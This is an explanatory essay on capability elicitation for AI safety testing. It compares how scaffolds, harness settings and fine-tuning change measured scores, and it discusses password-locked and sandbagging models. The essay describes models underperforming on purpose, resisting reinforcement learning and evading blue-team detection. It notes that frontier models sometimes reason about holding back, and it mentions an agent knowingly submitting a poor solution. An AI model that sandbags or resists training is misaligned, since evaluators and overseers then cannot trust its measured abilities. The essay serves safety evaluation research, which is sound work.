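In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much an outsider could improve a model after its developer had finished with it. METR recommended that developers leave a safety margin for such improvements, and it needed the estimate to judge how wide the margin should be.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups. They included programming puzzles, server repairs, two very easy hacking exercises, estimation problems, and questions from GAIA, a general-assistant benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. METR hadn't used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had stopped rising by that point.

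METR first tested the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions. In a basic loop with two tools, Bash (a shell) and Python, it solved 5% of the tasks. METR then tested OpenAI's two public releases of GPT-4, from March and June 2023, in the same loop. The June version solved 30%.

From there, METR kept the June model and changed the scaffold in three stages, which roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

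- It switched to OpenAI's format for chat messages and tool calls.
- It added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing the web and looking at images, and made the program more robust.
- It had the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best one.

The final agent solved 38%. OpenAI's training therefore added 25 or 26 points, depending on rounding, and METR's scaffold work added 8. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the final agent made about as much difference as OpenAI's training did.

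All of these agents had a shell from the start, so the 8-point gain measures improvements to a working scaffold. METR reports that the gain was not statistically significant. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of ±6 points. If those errors are independent, the results are compatible with anything from no gain to about 16 points. A developer using this study to set a safety margin would need one closer to 16 points than to 8.

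METR gave several reasons why the real figure might be higher. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI might have left more room for improvement. METR also had only limited access to the model and had not tried many obvious techniques. But the real figure might also be lower, because METR had included some task groups only after seeing a similar agent succeed at least once, which could exaggerate the differences between agents.

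The study also found that a scaffold can easily lower performance. METR ran the same model with two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built on the LangChain toolkit. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic loop, even after METR had repaired some of their faults. A tester who trusted a popular downloaded scaffold would have had a larger elicitation gap than one who carefully wrote a simple loop.

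### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

By 2026, AI companies had put far more work into scaffolds than METR could. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are programs in which a model writes and runs software, and each company optimizes its program for its own models. METR still took most of its measurements with the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and skeptics thought this made models look weaker than they were.

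In February 2026, METR tested how much the choice of scaffold affects a model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model's success rate falls to half. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, and it compared those results with new runs of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex.

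METR checked whether the differences could be due to chance using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results at random and recalculates the comparison. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, which favored Triframe but was not statistically significant. Earlier trials with three other models had also shown no major improvement.

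A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result. The performance of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly leveled off at its limit of 8 million tokens, so METR tried 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR also read transcripts of runs where a commercial scaffold had done much worse than METR's own. In some, the scoring program had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them.

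Other failures came from how the model behaved inside the scaffold. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by reporting to a user who didn't exist and offering to do more work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspected that the model was reluctant to uncheck items on its to-do list.

Failing to find a significant difference does not by itself show how large the difference could be. METR thought small changes to the commercial scaffolds might improve them moderately, and a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better there. It doubted that this would more than double the time horizon, but a doubling would matter a great deal to a claim that a model can't finish a ten-hour attack.

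METR raised the most serious objection to reading too much into the tie, which is that its tasks ran without any human input, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes along. Developers of commercial scaffolds may have put much of their effort into features that can't raise scores on such a benchmark, such as clear reports and asking for guidance at sensible points. This matters for misuse because an attacker can also work interactively. A test in which the model works alone may underestimate what it can do for an attacker who reads its reports and corrects its mistakes.

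### Differences of up to 28 points on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger effects. Starace registered predictions before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a planner with an executor, and a three-role design in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews progress and can call for revisions. Each combination of model and scaffold had three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from its middle level.

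The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. The faulty runs ended early because Anthropic's web-fetching tool returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong | Level 2, faulty runs excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
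| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This was true of the three Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. There, Opus, the strongest of the three, scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role design, the largest difference in the study. On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold changed its score by only 3 points, so a tester who used only those questions would have badly underestimated the scaffold's effect on the harder ones.

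The 28-point figure excludes the faulty runs, which were concentrated in the two planning scaffolds, where Opus completed only about 80% of its attempts at Level 2. If they count as wrong answers, the difference is 14 points. Excluding them is reasonable, since the fault was in the software, not the scaffold. But questions whose web pages are difficult to fetch may also be harder than average, in which case excluding those runs inflates the scores of the scaffolds that hit the error. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were missing some runs.

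The scaffolds also had different tools, which is a bigger problem. The planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, while ReAct had a browser that the model had to operate page by page. So the difference between 56% and 84% may come from the search tool rather than the planning. The statistical analysis gives some support to this explanation, because two quite different designs with the same tools had nearly the same effect. Compared with ReAct, the three-role design multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by about 3.3, and the planner with an executor by about 3.6.

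Comparing only those two designs removes the problem, and some large differences remain. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with the planner and executor and 75.2% with the three-role design. At Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with the planner and executor, far below its score with the three-role design, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both (84.9% and 84.3%). The better scaffold can therefore differ from one model to another, even when the tools are identical.

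Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning to save money. Planning scaffolds make a model think before it acts, which a model with reasoning turned on would do anyway. With reasoning on, ReAct might have matched them, much as step-by-step prompts stopped helping once developers had trained models to reason unprompted. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference would remain. Chance alone would also produce a difference of a few points between the best and worst of three scores, because that difference can't be negative. GPT-5.5's differences of 4 and 6 points may be mostly due to chance.

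Starace also cites a forecasting paper by Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software repairs with light elicitation and 62.2% with thorough elicitation. That comparison covers all the testers' elicitation work, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

### What the model remembers between moves

The largest recent differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. It gives players no instructions, so they have to work out each game's rules and goal by exploring. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with human testers, so it can be low even when the player wins.

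In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. This puzzled researchers at OpenAI, since the same model had just proved the cycle double cover conjecture. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they read the model's attempts and found that much of its confusion came from the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

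The researchers changed two settings. They kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and they summarized older context instead of deleting it, a method called compaction that AISI also used. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. Both settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI had trained the model to work with them.

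ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, replied that a standard setup without special settings for each company keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort on non-public games.

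| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. It cost about $17,000 to $23,000 per run, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

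A tester who had only the standard harness and raised the reasoning effort one level at a time, from low to maximum, would have seen successive gains of 21, 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. Many testers would have concluded that the model was approaching its limit at around 65%, and those following a rule to stop when returns diminish would have stopped. The elicitation gap at that point was at least 37 points. With the adapted harness, reasoning effort hardly mattered, because scores were already close to 100% at every level.

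The difference persisted in the next version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapted one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%. With the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one score for each model, has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. So the choice of harness changed which model appeared best. By contrast, Ndzomga (2026), which Starace also cites, found that across 33 scaffolds and eight benchmarks, the scaffold shifted models' scores but left their order fairly stable.

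Comparing scores across the two harnesses can also make progress look faster than it was. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, an increase of 92 points in two months. About 55 of those points remain when both models use the standard harness, and the other 37 come from the adapted harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this criticism of OpenAI, which had cited the higher score when it declared that artificial general intelligence had arrived. But the headline goes too far, because the score came from the model and the harness together. No harness had come close to 99.9% with GPT-5.6.

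The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for agents, make a more extreme claim. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The two figures are comparable only if they come from similar games. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard, which suggests that the public games are easier, and a developer can also adjust a scaffold to games it has seen. Even so, a difference of almost 70 points is too large to ignore.

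Scaffolds can also do part of the task. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The distinction between model and tools matters less for an inability claim here than with the hand-built pipeline of Riegler and colleagues, because the model built these tools itself.

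### Why the results disagree

Each study compared a different pair of things, and the size of the effect mostly follows from that.

| Study | Model | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | GPT-4 | Basic loop with a shell against a much improved agent | 8 points, not significant |
| METR, 2026 | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Plain scaffolds against commercial ones | None significant |
| Starace | Opus 4.7 | ReAct against a three-role design with different tools | 14 or 28 points |
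| Starace | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Two planning designs with the same tools | 11 points |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning discarded against reasoning kept | 25 points |
| ARC Prize | GPT-6 Astra | Notes only against reasoning kept | 37 points |

The biggest differences appear where the weaker scaffold lacked something the model relied on. The standard ARC harness removed reasoning that OpenAI's models had learned to build on, and Starace's ReAct loop had no search tool. METR's scaffolds had no such defect, and adding more structure to them helped little. This gives some support to the concentration claim, because a tester can fix a missing tool or memory without searching the whole space of scaffolds. A checklist might catch most of these faults, but only those that someone has already noticed. Even at OpenAI, which had trained GPT-5.6 to keep its reasoning, researchers had to read transcripts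 before they saw what was wrong.

Such a defect does more harm in some tasks than in others. A programmer who forgets why a file looks as it does can read the file again, and so can a model in METR's software tasks. In an ARC game, the screen doesn't show the rules a player has worked out, so a player who forgets them has to start over. Long cyberattacks probably involve both situations, since an attacker can look at a compromised machine again but may not be able to recover the reasons for choosing it.

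Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can hide an effect completely. Starace predicted that planning first would help on questions with attached documents, but the results did not support this. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had already answered every such question at Level 2 correctly with ReAct, so no other scaffold could have scored higher. Haiku did so badly on questions with documents that its results were equally uninformative. Comparing scaffolds is useful only on tasks that the model solves some of the time, whereas a claim that a model cannot do something concerns tasks it has always failed.

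Averages over models or tasks hide differences in a similar way. METR's early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. A study that averaged the two models could find the scaffolds equally good, even though each model did better with a different one. Similarly, if two scaffolds each solve 50 out of 100 tasks, and 40 of those are the same, their averages are identical but together they solve 60. Someone choosing a scaffold for everyday use can ignore the extra ten, but they matter to a developer who claims that a model can't do a particular task.

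For that reason, METR's finding that commercial and plain scaffolds performed about equally well is good evidence that its time horizons are about right, but weaker evidence that changing the scaffold never turns a failure into a success. Running each failed task in two or three different scaffolds would test this directly. Starace recommends that testers run at least one alternative scaffold, which takes little effort compared with building a good one.

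### Waiting for the next model

METR's 2024 figures suggest a reason not to work hard on scaffolds. About a year of improvements added 8 points, while moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about 26. A company that spends months on a better scaffold may find that the next model does better without it. This happened faster on ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's two settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol up to 38.3% in late July. Five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, on games that had apparently been harder for its predecessor.

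This is sensible advice for someone who wants a task done and doesn't mind which model does it. It also partly applies to safety, because many attackers would rather switch to a newer model than try to get more out of an old one. An old model's hidden abilities matter less once a stronger model is just as easy to obtain. They still matter if the stronger model has better safeguards, or if the attacker has a copy of the old one that nobody can withdraw.

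Scaffolds can still add a lot to a better model. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 in the standard harness and gained another 37 points in the adapted one, so a developer who waits for the next model still has to test it in more than one scaffold. The argument for waiting also assumes that scaffold work takes months. METR did take months to gain 8 points, but OpenAI gained 25 points on the public games by changing two settings.

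## Whether fine-tuning can replace a search over prompts

After choosing the tools, the scaffold and the token limit, a tester still has to choose a prompt, and there are some 10^500 possibilities for a single paragraph. Fine-tuning might make searching them unnecessary. If some prompt could get a model to do a task without giving away the solution, the model's weights must already contain most of the skill. A little training on the task should then bring out the skill without anyone having to find the prompt.

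Training can also make progress where a search over prompts gets stuck. On the practice server, the model failed all 20 attempts under every wording, so the scores didn't show the tester which wording came closer to working. A demonstration, meaning a worked solution, allows a finer measurement. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the tester can measure how likely the model was to write each token of the solution. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make those tokens more likely, and their probabilities can improve with every small step, long before the model captures its first flag.

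Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives a reason to expect that a few training examples would be enough. Suppose a model does a task well when a user sets it but badly when a tester does. The two situations may differ only in a few cues, such as how the request is worded. Training could close the gap by making the model respond to the tester as it does to the user, which is a much smaller change than learning the skill from scratch.

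Let m′ be the model after training. If the argument is right, m′ does about as well on the plain question as the original model would with its best prompt. A failure by m′ would then be evidence that no prompt would make the original model succeed. This would give the tester a bound g for prompts, which testing cannot supply according to premise 4.

The argument depends on four assumptions:

1. The tester has good demonstrations, or a reward that reliably separates good answers from bad ones.
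2. Training converges on the skill with the data and compute available.
3. The model does not resist the training.
4. The best method open to the model resembles the demonstrations.

### Models with a password

To test the argument, researchers need a model with a skill that ordinary prompts don't elicit and a measure of how well the model performs when it uses that skill. Few natural examples are known, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password is the ground truth. The gap between that score and what a method achieves without the password shows how much the method missed.

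In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with about a billion whenever the password was missing. Other locked models solved mathematics problems, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, or explained what was wrong with code.

On the tasks with long written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. On the code critiques, training never brought the model up to its score with the password, probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which worked better than imitating the reference critiques.

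The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

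Training on one part of a locked subject usually unlocked the rest. In mathematics, 512 demonstrations from one area worked as well as 512 from all areas. In a model locked on both mathematics and code, demonstrations of one also helped unlock the other, even when each had its own password. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent. Training on a kind of problem the researchers had never locked did little, so a tester has to demonstrate at least part of the hidden ability.

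Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where a tester can recognize a good answer but can't write one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques. It did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely got the right answer, which left few correct answers to reward. When a locked model produced only random tokens, reinforcement learning failed.

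A reward quickly becomes useless as success gets rarer. If a model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of success per answer and nothing raises it, a run of 32,000 answers (fifty rounds of 640) has about a 97% chance of containing no success. The tester would then see a flat reward curve, as they would with a model that lacks the skill.

### Harder locks

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs, to make models that were harder to unlock. Fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden skills, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal signals while it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues also tried prompts with solved examples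 and training against refusals. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

Taylor and colleagues, many of them at AISI, ran a contest in which a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team had to find those two. It spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal signals, but classified only one of the five correctly. Cedar, one of the underperforming models, had learned to copy a weaker model so closely that neither reading its answers nor changing its prompts exposed it.

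The organizers then allowed training. For each test, the blue team trained each model many times on one transcript of Claude Opus 4 solving a problem. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it had with the password. Oak, the other underperforming model, did so only on InterCode-CTF, the set of security exercises that Palisade Research nearly solved in 2024. The blue team ran out of time to set up training with tools, so it missed Oak. The researchers later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 for the password.

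Training therefore improves performance as well as unlocking hidden abilities. Some of Oak's extra points must have come from better performance than the original model showed with the password, and one honest model gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. These gains made it difficult for the blue team to tell which models were hiding something. They are much less of a problem for an inability claim, because the tester wants the highest score the model can reach, whatever had been holding it back.

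A high score after training can be weak evidence of a model's ability, because the training may have given it the solution, as a prompt can. Most of the models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could replay the winning game.

Oak also shows that training on some tasks may not improve performance on others. Training it on other tasks brought almost no improvement on InterCode-CTF, whereas Cedar, which underperformed across many tests, improved on most of them after training on one. Clymer describes how this could mislead a developer who has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms only on a task in the second group, the training may not change that behavior. Training against refusals didn't help with Cedar or Oak, although it had worked on locked models in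 earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*.

A model can resist reinforcement learning more easily than supervised fine-tuning, because in reinforcement learning it produces the answers it learns from. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning failed to restore their skills, but supervised fine-tuning soon did. On a coding task, supervised fine-tuning worked even with demonstrations from a smaller model, once the researchers had filtered them for quality. The researchers had trained these models to resist, but current frontier models sometimes reason about holding back in this way if they know enough about their training.

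### How little has to change

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how many of a model's parameters training has to change. They trained only a small random selection of the parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it, which is still a small fraction of the billions of parameters in a large model.

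At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much information as a paragraph of text. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 1,660 bits. This similarity is roughly what one would expect if light training has the same effect as a prompt. But the 95% figure is a share of what full fine-tuning achieved, not of the best any strategy could achieve, so it doesn't measure the elicitation gap.

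Training can also teach a model something new, and two later papers offer a way to tell the difference. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines excess description length, which measures how much a model learns from a set of examples. The researchers take the examples in order and record how many bits it would take to encode each correct answer using the model's predictions at that point in training, with fewer bits for answers the model rates as more probable. They then subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same answers using the fully trained model's predictions.

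Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on 1,000 solved exercises, and its loss on each exercise is 40 bits at the start of training and 5 bits at the end. If the model already has the skill, its loss may be 40 bits on the first exercise and 5 bits on every later one, so the total excess over the final loss is 35 bits. If the model has to learn the skill, its loss might fall evenly from 40 bits to 5 over the whole set, for a total excess of 17,500 bits.

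*Bits That Count* (2026) found that bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from one example were enough to bring out the skill. The difference appeared in several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning.

The number of training examples needed to bring out a skill helps a developer decide who could misuse a model. If one example is enough, someone who can only write prompts may also be able to elicit the skill, while a skill that needs thousands is mainly a concern if attackers can fine-tune the model themselves. This measure is less useful when training fails, because the tester still has to explain the failure. The model may lack the skill, or the demonstrations may have been poor.

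### Methods that nobody demonstrates

Some researchers worry that a model might deliberately interfere with its own training, but Clymer is more concerned about ordinary failures, several of which involve the training demonstrations. People who are less skilled than a model can partly compensate by working longer, for instance by spending a week demonstrating something the model does in five minutes. That stops working once the model can do things that no person can do or even recognize as good work. In April 2026, nobody could have demonstrated a disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A tester could have trained a model on proofs of other theorems, or rewarded it for correct disproofs of this conjecture, but the reward would have helped only if the model already succeeded occasionally.

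Even a correct demonstration can teach the wrong method. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model that imitates a careful human may give up the rapid trial and error that suits it better. Similarly, in the fine-tuning contest of 2026, the winners reformulated the problem and beat models trained on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning can discover methods that nobody demonstrated, but it may miss a good method when there are many to try.

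Taylor and colleagues warn that models that reason at length develop their own styles of reasoning, which training on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. The training could then lower the performance that the tester was trying to elicit.

Clymer's most unusual example is a skill that a model acquires while it works. Suppose a future model has an internal memory that it updates as it goes, and training has taught it to learn from a few days of experience. It might also be able to learn from a month of experience, even though no training run lasted that long. To bring this out by fine-tuning, testers would have to train on month-long runs, but the standard methods for training models with such a memory work badly on very long sequences. Fine-tuning could therefore miss a skill that is useful to an attacker. Researchers couldn't easily build a locked model to study the problem, because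 they would first need a way to bring the skill out and measure it.

Training may also fail to correct a model that underperforms on only a few of many tasks, because correcting this barely changes its average error. Clymer adds that a model might detect whether it wrote the text it is continuing. It could then imitate demonstrations well during training and still do badly when it writes a whole answer itself. One remedy is to mix human and model text at irregular points in the demonstrations, so that the model can't predict which comes next.

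### Locked models and natural failures

The password experiments are good evidence about real models only if testers tend to miss real models' skills for reasons similar to those in the experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues doubt that the match is close. Their models follow a simple rule about when to perform well, while a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. They also trained most of the models to be good at the task before locking them, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might adapt to attempts to unlock it.

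Greenblatt and colleagues addressed part of this concern by training small models on a toy task that involved applying a series of functions to four digits. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others learned the task first and the lock later. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the total was still small. Clymer argues that a few varied tests of this kind could do much to address the concern, because there is a general reason to expect training to work however the underperformance arose.

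Training replaced the prompt for step-by-step reasoning, as the argument predicts. Once developers had trained models to reason without being asked, telling them to think step by step stopped making much difference, though the training took far more than a handful of demonstrations.

Other natural failures have nothing to do with prompts. GPT-4 Turbo needed a debugger to exploit most of its buffer overflows, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move in ARC-AGI-3, and AISI's models ran out of tokens during network attacks. No password-locked model represents these cases. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't estimate what a model would gain from tools, a scaffold, or a very large training run that teaches it new skills.

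### What developers do

Few developers promise in their published policies to train a model on the dangerous task itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies as of that December. Seven covered elicitation, and four of those mentioned fine-tuning. The table summarizes the passages METR quotes and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

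| Policy | Commitment on elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and refusing less; will consider the gain a realistic attacker could get from more |
| OpenAI | A version that almost never refuses; further fine-tuning depends on the access users will have, for example if OpenAI releases the weights |
| Microsoft | Fine-tuning on the capability under test, or prompts and scaffolds that enhance it |
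| G42 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolding and "other augmentations"; fine-tuning not named |
| Meta | Tools and scaffolds that an attacker might use; fine-tuning not named |
| Amazon | Tests of "maximal" capability; no method named |
| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning as one example |

The differences matter because training a model not to refuse is much weaker than training it on the task. Taylor and colleagues found that only training on the task unlocked Cedar and Oak. Microsoft's wording allows the company to use prompts and scaffolds instead of fine-tuning.

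A company's promise to test also doesn't show that it did so. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), a post by a former OpenAI employee, found that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for specific dangerous tasks, and found limited public evidence that it had followed through. A commenter whose team had helped start this kind of testing in 2022 was surprised that such training still wasn't the norm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework, the policy in the table, was still the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI was preparing another version, eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

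OpenAI carried out one detailed test of the stronger kind in August 2025, for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw it after release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore acted as an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

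Training gpt-oss raised its biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. In cybersecurity, it trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance. On nearly all of OpenAI's own tests in the two fields, the trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

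This comes close to a bounded inability claim, since it specifies the attacker's knowledge and budget. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods in cybersecurity. Neither imitating a stronger model's successful runs nor choosing the best of several actions at each step added more than four points. Repeated attempts were more promising, and the team estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 tries at each. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay hidden on a live system.

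The scaffold was the weakest part of the test. Most of the cybersecurity failures came from general faults, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and dropping good approaches too early. A different scaffold might have corrected some of these. Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and they list both as reasons they might have underestimated the model.

### What training covers

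A tester can combine fine-tuning with tools by training the model inside a scaffold, as OpenAI did. If the trained model still fails, that is evidence that other prompts in that scaffold would fail too. It is much weaker evidence that the model would fail in a scaffold with better memory or a debugger. On the practice server, training without a shell might improve the model's guesses, but the model still couldn't see why the server crashed. Training with a shell and a limit of 5,000 tokens might teach it to work faster, but the task could still need 50,000.

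Testing other scaffolds this way would require a separate training run for each, unless training in one carries over to the rest. The experiments with locked models measured transfer between tasks, not between scaffolds. A training run also can't cover tools that don't exist yet, so premise 3 is unaffected. Testers can, however, repeat the training when an important new tool appears.

Fine-tuning therefore weakens premise 4 mainly for prompts. If a model still fails by a wide margin after training on good demonstrations of the dangerous task itself, an undiscovered wording is unlikely to close the gap. This partly holds even for a model that hides its skills, because Mahran's proof that replies alone can't expose such a model doesn't cover changes to its weights. For tools, scaffolds and compute, premise 4 is nearly as strong as before. A developer who can fine-tune would usually learn more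 by trying other scaffolds and larger token limits than by rewording the prompt.

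## Estimating what a search has missed and deciding how much is enough

Even with fine-tuning, there are too many scaffolds, tools and token limits for a tester to try them all. But a tester who picks strategies at random can use standard statistical methods to draw conclusions about the whole set from a small sample.

### What 200 failures show

Suppose a tester draws 200 strategies independently from a large pool, runs each one once on the practice server, and sees every one fail. If a share p of the pool succeeds, the probability of 200 failures is (1 − p)^200. This drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1.5% of the pool succeeds. After n failures and no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

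A dangerous strategy could still exist within that limit. If the true share is 0.1%, the tester had an 82% chance of seeing only failures. A thousand later users who each draw one strategy from the same pool would have a 63% chance of at least one success, because 1 − 0.999^1000 is about 0.63. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million failures, which would cost $30 million at $10 a run.

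The draws also have to be independent. A tester might build 200 strategies by combining 10 scaffolds with 20 wordings. If the wording never changes the result, the 200 strategies count as only 10 draws, and the limit is 26%.

The "share" is also undefined until someone specifies the pool. A tester who picked uniformly at random from the 10^500 possible prompts would get gibberish every time and could truthfully report that almost no prompts work. A useful pool resembles what people will try, with common strategies drawn more often than rare ones. Records of how people used the developer's previous model are one possible starting point.

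Testers can learn more from the same 200 failures by noting what the model did in each run. A discovery curve plots the number of different approaches seen against the number of runs, much as ecologists plot species found against animals caught. Suppose the model tried 28 approaches in the first 100 runs and 12 new ones in the second 100. The curve is flattening, but new approaches are still appearing.

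In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 200 runs produced 40 approaches and 14 of those appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate is 14/200, or 7%. About one run in 14 would then produce a new approach, which is a good reason to continue.

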